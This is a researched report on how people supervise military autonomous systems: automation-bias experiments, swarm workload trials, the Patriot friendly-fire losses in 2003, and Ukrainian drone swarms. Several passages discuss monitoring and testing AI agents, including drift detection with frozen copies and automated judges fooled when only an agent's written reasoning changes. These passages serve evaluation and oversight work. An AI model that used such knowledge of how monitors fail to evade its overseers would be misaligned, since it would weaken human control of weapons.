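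Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice has used the system well, so changing an answer is also not automation bias in itself. Horowitz and Kahn separately examined the changes made by people who had done badly during practice. When these people changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, they improved it about 50% of the time if they had little AI background and nearly 70% of the time if they had the most. This is better evidence for the value of experience than the curve is.

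Other influences on switching after AI advice were small. Harder pictures raised the switching rate by 3.5 percentage points, and a description of extensive testing raised it by 1.7 points. Each practice round a person got right lowered it by 1.1 points, which fits the idea that people who feel competent rely less on advice. Together, all the factors in this analysis explained about 1.5% of the variation in whether people switched.

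People also judged human and algorithmic advisers by different standards. They were most likely to follow a human whom the survey described as well tested, but they preferred the algorithm if the adviser was still in training.

### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university.

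| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Practice rounds right | 77% | 52% |
| AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| General trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

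The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The adjusted rates are about twice the unadjusted ones, mainly because they leave out rounds when the algorithm was right. The adjustment also accounts for differences in sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

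Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but their counts make this doubtful. They describe an analysis of advice that contradicted a person's first answer. The analysis covers 516 rounds, but the 236 cadets had only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with advice). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

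The advice would have been right in about half of these rounds (258), and the study counts 229 of them as rejections because the cadet did not switch answers. Judging by their practice scores, most of those cadets had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

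The cadets' better result on wrong advice holds up, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, explains it, but admit that they cannot prove this. In their regression, neither AI background nor practice scores had a statistically significant effect after controlling for which group a person belonged to. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, it should also have protected the better-informed civilians. The academy's selection of students or the three years between the two surveys could also explain the difference.

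Another difficulty is that the civilians got only 52% right in practice, on a question with two possible answers, no time limit and nothing hidden in the picture. That is hardly better than guessing, so many of them may have misunderstood the task or not tried very hard. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so it is hard to call this automation bias. Assigning some cadets at random to a course on AI errors, and comparing them with the rest, would test the effect of training much more directly.

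### Why trust and performance part

The cadets and the civilians had almost the same general trust in AI but behaved differently. A questionnaire measures a person's opinion of AI as a whole, whereas performance depends on which pieces of advice they accept.

Suppose an operator working alone is right 70% of the time and a machine 90%, and their mistakes are independent. If each decision has two possible answers, they disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the machine is right in 27 of those. An operator who always defers to the machine gets 90 of the 100 decisions right, and one who never does gets 70. To get more than 90 right, the operator must overrule the machine in more of the seven cases where it alone is wrong than of the 27 where it alone is right, counting cases rather than percentages.

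If decoys cut the machine's accuracy to 40%, an operator who always defers to it gets only 40 of 100 decisions right. Trust that was nearly ideal is now far too high, even though the screen may look the same.

Experience is a poor guide to a machine's reliability because people learn from few cases. A machine that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting its first ten cases all right, which can make it look perfect. Otherwise, it makes at least one mistake in those ten, which can make it look broken. Earlier research found both reactions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people distrust a system that has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. They also cite an experiment in which people blamed themselves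 for an AI's bad advice and kept relying on it.

The same record can affect different people differently. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 participants to supervise a simulated swarm that was searching for 30 survivors. They could spread the swarm out to cover the ground faster or draw it in to detect survivors more reliably. They reported every rise or fall in their trust as it happened and solved subtraction problems on the side. Williams and colleagues then fitted this equation:

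Next trust = A × present trust + B × P + G

P is the swarm's recent rate of finding survivors minus its average rate so far. A is the share of present trust that carries over to the next moment, B is how strongly trust responds to performance, and G is a constant. A, B and G can each take one value when the swarm is doing better than before and another when it is doing worse, so trust can fall faster than it rises.

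The participants fell into three groups. About 59% responded in broadly similar ways to good and bad spells, while 33% were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it. The remaining 8%, or about four people, were quick to gain trust and slow to lose it. Using a separate equation for each group, rather than one for everybody, reduced the largest prediction errors.

The groups do not fit their descriptions exactly. For those who lose trust quickly, B is negative, so an improvement in performance alone lowers their trust. The study measured how trust changed but not whether each change was justified, so its results do not show which of the three groups was best calibrated.

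### Explanation, training and adjustable autonomy

Explanations have a mixed record as a remedy. The RoboLeader operators benefited from short ones, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in that review made people question the machine's output and check it independently.

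Understanding a machine better may not be enough either. Maathuis and Cools cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured learning exercises improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Showing operators evidence they can check is therefore probably more useful than showing them a longer account of the machine's reasoning.

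Another remedy is to tell people how thoroughly developers have tested a system. This had a clear effect on the cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The matched civilians hardly reacted, with rates of 11.7% and 11.4%. (Elsewhere in the same study, the overall switching rates are about twice as high, so the comparison is more dependable than the exact percentages.)

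In this experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the other, but the cadets had no way of knowing this. Their response was reasonable. Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign of calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were accurate. But it also means that an exaggerated test report could lead well-trained officers to rely on a bad system more than civilians would.

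Training operators with automation that sometimes breaks down or gives bad advice would address the recovery problem more directly, because they would practise taking over. Earlier research had found that this kind of training changes how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used it. The harm to recovery they measured may therefore be larger than it would be in a crew that had rehearsed breakdowns.

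Adjustable autonomy lets the operator change mid-mission how much the machines do. Barnes and colleagues describe one form in which the operator calls a "play" and the software carries out a prepared response to an immediate tactical problem. An adaptive system makes the change itself when it detects an emergency or an overloaded operator, under rules the operator accepted before the mission.

Both ideas aim to avoid the choice between heavy workload and slow recovery, but neither of the recent proposals shows that this works with people. The participants who drove a swarm with a robot helper only asked for a way to switch, and Maathuis and Cools ran their model of changing authority with assumed values and no participants. Switching also adds work, because the operator has to notice that a change is needed and make it, probably at the busiest moment of the mission.

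An adaptive system could spare the operator this work, but it has to judge the operator's state correctly. Williams and colleagues hope that their equation will let a swarm estimate its supervisor's trust while it works and guide that trust towards an appropriate level. To determine that level, the swarm would also have to estimate its own reliability, which is hardest when an opponent is deceiving its sensors. If it then overestimated its reliability, it would encourage the supervisor to trust it when they should be taking over.

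### Students, short sessions and few machines

Horowitz and Kahn justified sampling the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this identification task differently. The later study found a large difference between civilians and cadets, although part of it may come from how the two groups approached the survey. Cadets are also not experienced officers, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the work with non-commissioned officers, other services and people later in their careers.

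The typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the supervisors of the search swarm had one minute of practice and two full sessions. Neither study lasted long enough to show how people behave over weeks of using a system that almost never fails, when complacency should be worst. The participants were also in no danger, and their mistakes about aircraft could not kill anyone. Fear might make a crew more careful, or quicker to accept whatever answer the system gives.

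The groups of machines were also small or simple to control. The convoy operator supervised three vehicles with the agent's help. The search swarm had more members, but its supervisor controlled them all with one slider that set the width of the formation. These experiments cannot show how someone would cope with 50 machines that each needed a separate decision.

People in the surveys also had to commit to their own answer before they saw any advice. A military reviewer often sees the machine's proposal first and may never form an independent opinion, so the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice may underestimate the rate among such reviewers. The surveys could measure errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The supervisor of a large group is especially exposed to errors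 of omission, because nobody can check every camera for what the software missed.

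## Field trials and military exercises

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) moved research on how many machines one person can supervise from the laboratory to the field, with six exercises in mock towns on US Army training grounds. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, roboticist Julie Adams says the aim was a system of up to 250 ground and air robots that one person could deploy across ten city blocks for about three and a half hours.

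Adams worked on a team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN. The team's robots were small and cheap, at roughly $750 to $3,900 each. During the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, she measured how hard the swarm's commanders were working. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

### How the commander ran the swarm

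The commander sat in a building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander used handheld controllers to open a menu of "tactics", such as watching a building from outside or exploring its interior. The commander could choose the vehicles for a task or let a central program, the dispatcher, pick suitable ones nearby. Each vehicle then planned its own route. Drones with low batteries could request a replacement and fly back.

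The team also wrote a mission plan in advance and divided it into phases, which the commander started by pressing virtual buttons. The robots usually gathered information in the first phase, located an important target in the second, and secured it in the third.

The commander supervised plans instead of individual vehicles, an approach that eased the approval queue in the earlier model. In one case, a single order was meant to cover nearly 60 vehicles. The commander decided when each phase began, which places to search and how to act on what the robots found. Software decided how the vehicles reached those places and often which ones went.

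Printed tags, similar to the square codes on parcels, stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and high-value targets. This made the robots' task easier, because a robot that read a tag looked up its meaning and responded as the scenario required, without having to tell fighters from civilians itself. Some tags could disable a robot by radio, which forced the commander to deal with losses. The exercise tested coordination and supervision under pressure, but it gives almost no evidence about how well the robots could recognise real targets.

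The phrase "a single human" also needs qualification, because while the commander ran the swarm, other people set up the dispatcher, changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and passed on radio messages. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles. Its commander followed the mission but did not directly command the swarm. An operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of the robots. OFFSET is evidence that one person can direct many robots, but an army would need several people to keep them running.

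### Counting the robots

At Fort Campbell, the Raytheon team's swarms had up to 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots, plus simulated vehicles that appeared alongside the real ones on the commander's display. The numbers in any one session were smaller. The main single-commander sessions that Adams and colleagues used to measure workload had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, so the total exceeded 100 only when simulated vehicles were counted. Both of the team's commanders worked together on the largest swarm, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles.

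Mixing real and simulated vehicles is a sensible way to test a large swarm at low cost, since the commander gives both kinds the same orders. But the simulated vehicles probably made less work for the commander, because they always carried out their orders and real ones might not.

Vehicles in the count were also not necessarily moving. On 16 November the team prepared 91 real vehicles and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The number active at any moment dropped steeply as tags disabled them. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the rest of the session, about an hour and a half, though not necessarily all of them were active at once.

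### Measuring workload

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks trained on an earlier laboratory task, in which people supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, converted these signals into estimates of mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. Adams and colleagues then combined the parts every five seconds:

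Estimated workload = 100 × (measured parts + assumed parts) / 70.4

The maximum in the model of the laboratory task is 70.4. Estimates of 60 or more counted as overload, and estimates of 25 or less counted as underload.

The researchers filled gaps in the measurements with assumed values. The eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used an average value from the laboratory model for visual workload. That part of the estimate could not rise when a commander searched the display frantically, although one of the commanders judged vision to be the largest part of the work, at 35%. Speech data was missing from several sessions. The noise meter malfunctioned in every session, and even in the five sessions with usable readings, these made up only 22% of the data. The researchers replaced the rest with random values drawn from around the average noise level.

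The researchers obtained 12,181 usable estimates over 12 sessions, of which 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. The published overload figure of 3.2% comes from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Overload occurred in eight sessions, and the longest spell on 16 November lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. In her interview with Oregon State University, Adams says the commanders told her afterwards that they had never felt unable to continue.

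Some periods were much harder than average. On 16 November, visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. Launching them together blocked many of their routes. The commander would normally have waited for the robots to clear the blockages themselves, but issued new orders early to get them out over the town. About 16% of the estimates from this period were in the overload range, compared with 5% after the visitors left.

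The longest period of overload came later, when the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were disabled and which needed batteries. Automation had made it easy to give orders to many vehicles, but the commander still had to find out what had happened to them. Adams reports that workload followed a similar pattern across the exercise, rising while a commander prepared a tactic and falling once it was under way. Starting a prepared mission plan hardly changed it.

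Workload did not simply rise with the number of robots or the difficulty of field conditions. The session with the highest share of overload, 9.5%, used only simulated vehicles and took place in a hotel conference room on a rainy day.

### How far to trust the OFFSET result

The 3% figure could be too low, because the visual estimate could not rise at busy moments. It could also be too high, because on 16 November the estimates showed physical overload in a person who was hardly moving. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress and fatigue, which affect heart rate and breathing. The commander's own ratings were also often lower than the estimates. At the start of the longest period of overload, the estimate was about 61 and the commander's rating was 39 on a scale of 100.

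A bigger problem is that there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and had been on the team for four years. During a session with strong winds and repeated network failures, the display did not show an order the commander had just given. The commander fixed the software during the mission, which pushed the workload estimate into overload. An ordinary soldier could not have done this and might have had to stop.

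Accidental network failures kept the robots on the ground for much of the session that day. Robots also lost contact when buildings blocked their signal, but nobody jammed them as an enemy would. The design assumed that the commander had a reliable link to the battlefield.

Finally, the study measured workload, stress and fatigue, but not whether the commander made good decisions. Research on automation bias suggests that a person can feel comfortable while missing most of what a swarm does. A stronger trial would give soldiers from outside the development team the same mission with 25, 50 and 100 robots in random order, then score the errors they caught as well as their workload.

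### Air combat

DARPA has also tested software that flies a fighter jet in place of a pilot. In its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The program received its opponent's exact position, which real sensors cannot guarantee, so the result showed skill at manoeuvring more than readiness for combat.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme later put such software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots on board could take control at any time. DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights, but did not say which aircraft won.

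ACE also studied trust through pilots' behaviour. Researchers fitted a training jet with sensors and gave the pilot a separate task while software appeared to handle the flying. A pilot who keeps looking up to check on the software has little attention for the other task. How often the pilot looks up shows how much they rely on the software, though calibrated trust would also require them to look up when something is wrong.

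Other trials pair an uncrewed aircraft with crewed ones. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat flew with an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft, both crewed. The fighter tracked a target drone and shared the data. The MQ-28, which handled some of its own flying, moved into position and shot the drone down with a missile after the E-7A's crew authorised the attack. The trial showed that this arrangement can work, but one shot is not enough to establish how reliable it is.

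### The Orchestrator challenge

In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a competition for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The software would let commanders direct mixed groups of vehicles in ordinary language, through speech, text or touch. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in awards. Companies go through increasingly difficult stages and are eliminated if they fail one.

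Breaking Defense (2026) describes the goal as letting one servicemember without special training direct a group of vehicles. DIU doesn't promise this in its announcement, which gives no number of vehicles per person, no acceptable error rate and no test results.

The proposal goes well beyond what OFFSET demonstrated. The OFFSET commanders were experts who chose from menus, whereas Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants to avoid "clicking through menus". Menus take longer to learn than ordinary language but are less ambiguous. If a commander says "search the riverbank and stay clear of the village", the software has to decide how far away to stay and whether to skip the part of the riverbank that runs past the houses. It could show the commander its interpretation before acting, but checking takes time, and the commander may not notice a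 small mistake on the map.

Donovan also says that the human must keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This would be worth measuring in the competition. After each trial, the judges could ask the operator where the vehicles were, what they were about to do and which instruction they were following, then compare the answers with the system's records. Otherwise, a company whose vehicles complete their missions could pass every stage even if the operator had lost track of them.

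### What 300 successes can prove

Demonstrations often reveal common failures but are poor at ruling out rare ones. Suppose a swarm completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers could therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but no lower. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

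The Raytheon team completed 20 sessions at Fort Campbell. Even if all of them had succeeded, that would only rule out failure rates above about 14%.

This calculation requires independent trials. Suppose testers run the 300 trials in 30 batches of ten, with the same software state, weather and opponent throughout each batch, and all ten trials in a batch succeed or fail together. The testers then have only 30 independent results, which rule out failure rates above about 10% rather than 1%.

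The independence of results is especially doubtful for language-model agents. Richard and colleagues point out that the output of each step an agent takes becomes the input to the next, so an early variation can change everything that follows. If the agent also remembers earlier trials, the second trial tests a slightly different system from the first. Ignoring these dependencies makes the results look more certain than they are.

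The trials must also resemble real missions. Suppose one kind of jamming occurs in 2% of missions and always makes the swarm fail. If the test script leaves it out, a million successful trials will not reveal the problem. An opponent who discovers this weakness can use that jamming in every mission, so even an accurate failure rate from past missions may not hold for future ones.

### When the group or the software changes

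A test of ten robots is weak evidence of how 100 will behave, because the number of pairs that could get in each other's way rises from 45 to 4,950. The blocked routes on 16 November were a problem of this kind, and the vehicles could not always solve it without the commander. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team used its simulator to test for congestion before exercises. This can help if the simulated robots obstruct each other as real ones do.

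Rare failures also become more likely as a group grows. If each robot has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure per mission, a mission with 100 robots has a 63% chance of at least one. Whether this matters depends on the failure. Losing one camera may barely affect a search, but one attack on the wrong people can be a disaster.

Adding agents to a staff of AI agents also multiplies the number of tests needed, until covering every interaction becomes impractical, according to work cited by Richard and colleagues. They also cite a review of ten recent methods for coordinating agents. Seven of the ten reported effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so an army that tested two such designs only once each could easily buy the worse one.

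Once a system is updated, its earlier successes belong to a version no longer in use, so testers usually repeat some or all of their tests after a declared change. But an agent that keeps memories can start to behave differently without any new software, and its version number will stay the same. Richard and colleagues describe a possible safeguard, in which testers keep a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically give it the same inputs as the one in service. A growing difference between their outputs would show that the system in service had changed, but not whether the change was bad, since the system may have learned something useful about the situation.

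They also favour reopening a whole system's approval when agents join it or its structure changes, because agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

### Ten claims to test

Announcements often promise "rigorous testing" of military AI without explaining what the tests would have to prove. The Pentagon used this phrase in June 2026 about its network of AI agents. Richard and colleagues argue that confidence in such a system requires a claim about it, evidence for the claim, and an argument that the evidence applies in the field. They consider that argument the weakest of the three for agents. An agent may pass every required test, but both the agent and its conditions may be different in service.

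They propose ten narrower claims in place of the single broad claim that a system works. The table lists these in plain terms, with one possible source of evidence for each.

| Claim | What testers would have to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mission limits | The agent is reliable in one defined role and setting | Scenarios sampled from that setting |
| Sound steps | They can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Records of each decision and use of a tool |
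| Enforceable rules | The system checks serious actions against written rules first | A checker that blocks forbidden actions |
| Detecting change | They can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Many runs of one task from the same starting state |
| Explaining change | They can find its cause and judge whether it was justified | Runs that differ only in the agent's memory |
| Correcting errors | An authorised correction reaches everything that relied on the old information in time | Links from each item to its copies and the conclusions drawn from it |
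| Combination | They can measure and explain how the whole differs from its separately tested parts | The same scenarios with agents arranged differently |
| Messages | They can observe and test what agents send each other | Deliberately distorted messages |
| Spread of errors | They can trace a failure to its origin | Known faults planted at handovers |
| Emergent behaviour | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Monitoring during trials and in service |

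The first claim is based on an idea from self-driving cars, whose developers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car is meant to operate. Such limits are harder to write for a military system because an opponent will try to create conditions outside them. For a search swarm, they might cover the terrain, the number of aircraft and the longest acceptable loss of contact. The swarm would then need some way to detect that it had exceeded them.

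The second claim requires examining long records of an agent's work, which a language model could do much faster than a person. However, Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of such automated judges by as much as 90%. They recommend using these judges to find cases that deserve attention, not to certify a system.

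Some evidence can only come from actual use, so one proposal is to have approvals expire under set conditions and to name an owner for any uncertainty that remains. This is a sensible way to stop old test results from justifying a system indefinitely after it has changed. But armed forces would be using the system before they had all the evidence about it, which is easier to accept if it plans supplies than if it recommends targets.

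Richard and colleagues' proposals are largely untested, and many of the methods they suggest come from preliminary papers on civilian software. Secret military programmes may already have better methods.

The ten claims also don't cover whether the operator can understand the system, notice a problem and intervene in time. Richard and colleagues did not assess how to show this, and they call it the largest gap. OFFSET's workload measurements provide a small part of the missing evidence. Testers could gather more by planting errors during an exercise, such as a robot searching the wrong building or an agent relying on an old report, and recording how many the commander notices while there is still time to act.

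## Wartime use and accident records

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries faced real errors in combat, and the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

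### The Tornado and the F-18

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the Tornado accident. In the early hours of 23 March, the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen that indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

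Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all the coalition aircraft used, although the codes might not have helped if the aircraft's equipment had no power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The British inquiry found that if the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

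(The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous", but it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software was acting alone.)

The American and British governments stressed different failures. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and said that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, and five of the others concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and IFF procedures. Both accounts can be true, but the American one doesn't explain why those procedures allowed the crew to shoot down an allied aircraft.

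*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how Patriot shot down the F-18. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F-18.

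The radar supplied a false track, the order removed the last barrier to firing, and the seeker locked on to the F-18, which happened to be there. No person or single machine selected the aircraft. Under the standby rule, a routine order also gave permission to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it concluded that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He is persuasive about the launch, because under that arrangement anyone who lost track of one setting would have made the same mistake. Whether the director could have stopped the missile afterwards depends on what his display showed in the remaining seconds.

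### More control or better supervisors

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the invasion. Patriot performed very well against missiles, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The difficulty was that it also had to avoid hitting coalition aircraft, which made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace.

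The two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but nearly one in five of the 11 engagements Hawley counts. When enemies are this rare, even a tiny rate of mistaken identity makes friendly aircraft a large share of the targets.

The overall figure also combines two kinds of threat. In ten of the 11 engagements the system reported a ballistic missile, and it was right nine times. In the remaining engagement it mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. A crew could therefore have had good reason to trust the computer about ballistic missiles, but no reason from this war to trust it about anti-radiation missiles.

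The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed badly in many exercises. It admitted that it often had too little data to identify exact causes. The board's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how it reached these conclusions.

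Hawley agrees that the trust was misplaced but is less optimistic about fixing the problem. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles, and the Army's early guidance was not to use that mode. After Patriot's use against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper. He now says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules on human control. The general who asked for his help in 2004 described the crews' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley doubts that training alone can solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a system for hours while nothing happens.

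The Tornado shooting is a problem for the board's remedy, because the Patriot crew already had the authority to wait and a minute in which to use it, but no reason to doubt the screen. A working transponder would have prevented the false classification, according to the British inquiry, and tighter criteria might have done so too. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks for such earlier causes in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software, and uses the Patriot shootings as one of its four cases. Another is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with a tanker, which killed 10 sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

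Requiring approval from higher up also had a drawback. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. Hawley still favours a high degree of automation against large salvos, which people are too slow to handle one missile at a time.

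Hawley has a stake in this account, since the shootings vindicated a warning the Army had ignored. But the Defense Science Board made the same criticism of the crews' training, and the experiments on automation bias are consistent with his account. He reports that by 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but it had not lengthened their training by much and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests whenever events departed from the script.

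### Jamming and drone control in Ukraine

Jamming can cut drone pilots in Ukraine off from their drones even when the pilots have plenty of time, whereas the Patriot crews had a working connection to their machine but too little time. Both sides have responded to jamming partly by making drones less dependent on the link and partly by making the link harder to break.

Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones generally follow routes that planners assign before launch, according to *Drone Swarms* (2026), a post by Artem Veselov on the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi. They need no pilot in flight. But the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that in early 2026 Russia struck vehicles and railways chiefly with drones that used Starlink satellites and mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for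 the others. Jamming has therefore led to better communication links as well as more independent drones.

*Multi-drone control* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) describes a system for delivering cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the group's drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite positioning. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last few minutes. According to the ministry, one of the first battalions to make regular use of the system doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not give the size of the groups.

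The ministry also says that flying without GPS makes the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. But it says they navigate using secure communications, so a jammer that could break that connection would presumably still disrupt them.

Ukraine uses a similar division of labour for heavy bomber drones. Their targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction, and the pilot has little to do on the way. The unit Lasar's Group uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*.

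Five drones per pilot is well below the 17 that one pilot could in theory handle under the basic fan-out formula, if each drone flies by itself for 50 minutes and needs three minutes of attention. But if five drones arrive together, the last one waits 12 minutes, and with 17 it would wait 48. The reporting doesn't include the unit's reason for choosing five, but the delay when drones arrive together is a likely one.

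In both arrangements, software handles the long journey and a person takes over at the end, so scarce human attention goes where judgment matters most. The link therefore has to work when the drone is closest to the enemy's jammers. If it fails then, what the drone does depends on the software's fallback rule, which neither account describes.

### Drones that divide an attack among themselves

A group of drones is a swarm if the drones coordinate with each other, not just if they share a pilot. The best-known Ukrainian example of such coordination uses software from the company Swarmer. In a typical mission, according to The Decoder, a human operator marks the area to attack and authorises the strike. A reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position, and two drones carrying explosives follow that route. The drones then coordinate which one attacks and when. If one drops out, the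 others take over its task, much as the aircraft did in the desert search.

The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor relays a Wall Street Journal report in which a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used Swarmer's software in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. Other units had used up to eight drones, and tests had involved as many as 25. Swarmer planned to test it with more than 100. The newsletter adds that some accounts describe the technology as still in testing and others as in regular use.

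The officer also said that a mission takes three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. For a mission with three drones, that is one person per drone instead of three. This is a large reduction for an army short of trained crews, but still far from one soldier commanding dozens of aircraft.

Swarmer's chief executive, Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that linked drones can exchange targets, choose the right payload for each and confirm the damage afterwards. Ordinary soldiers could then set basic mission parameters and leave "the hard stuff" to the swarm, in the magazine's paraphrase. He was describing what the software is meant to do, and his account doesn't show that units use all of these functions in combat. The missions that the officer described were much simpler.

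Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the drones' networks and that operations remain small. It also says that analysts consider these missions the first known routine use of swarming in combat. Israel had reported a swarm strike in 2021, so that claim depends on the word "routine". Much of the coverage of these missions appears to come from the same Wall Street Journal report, so several articles that agree may all rely on one officer's testimony and the company's statements.

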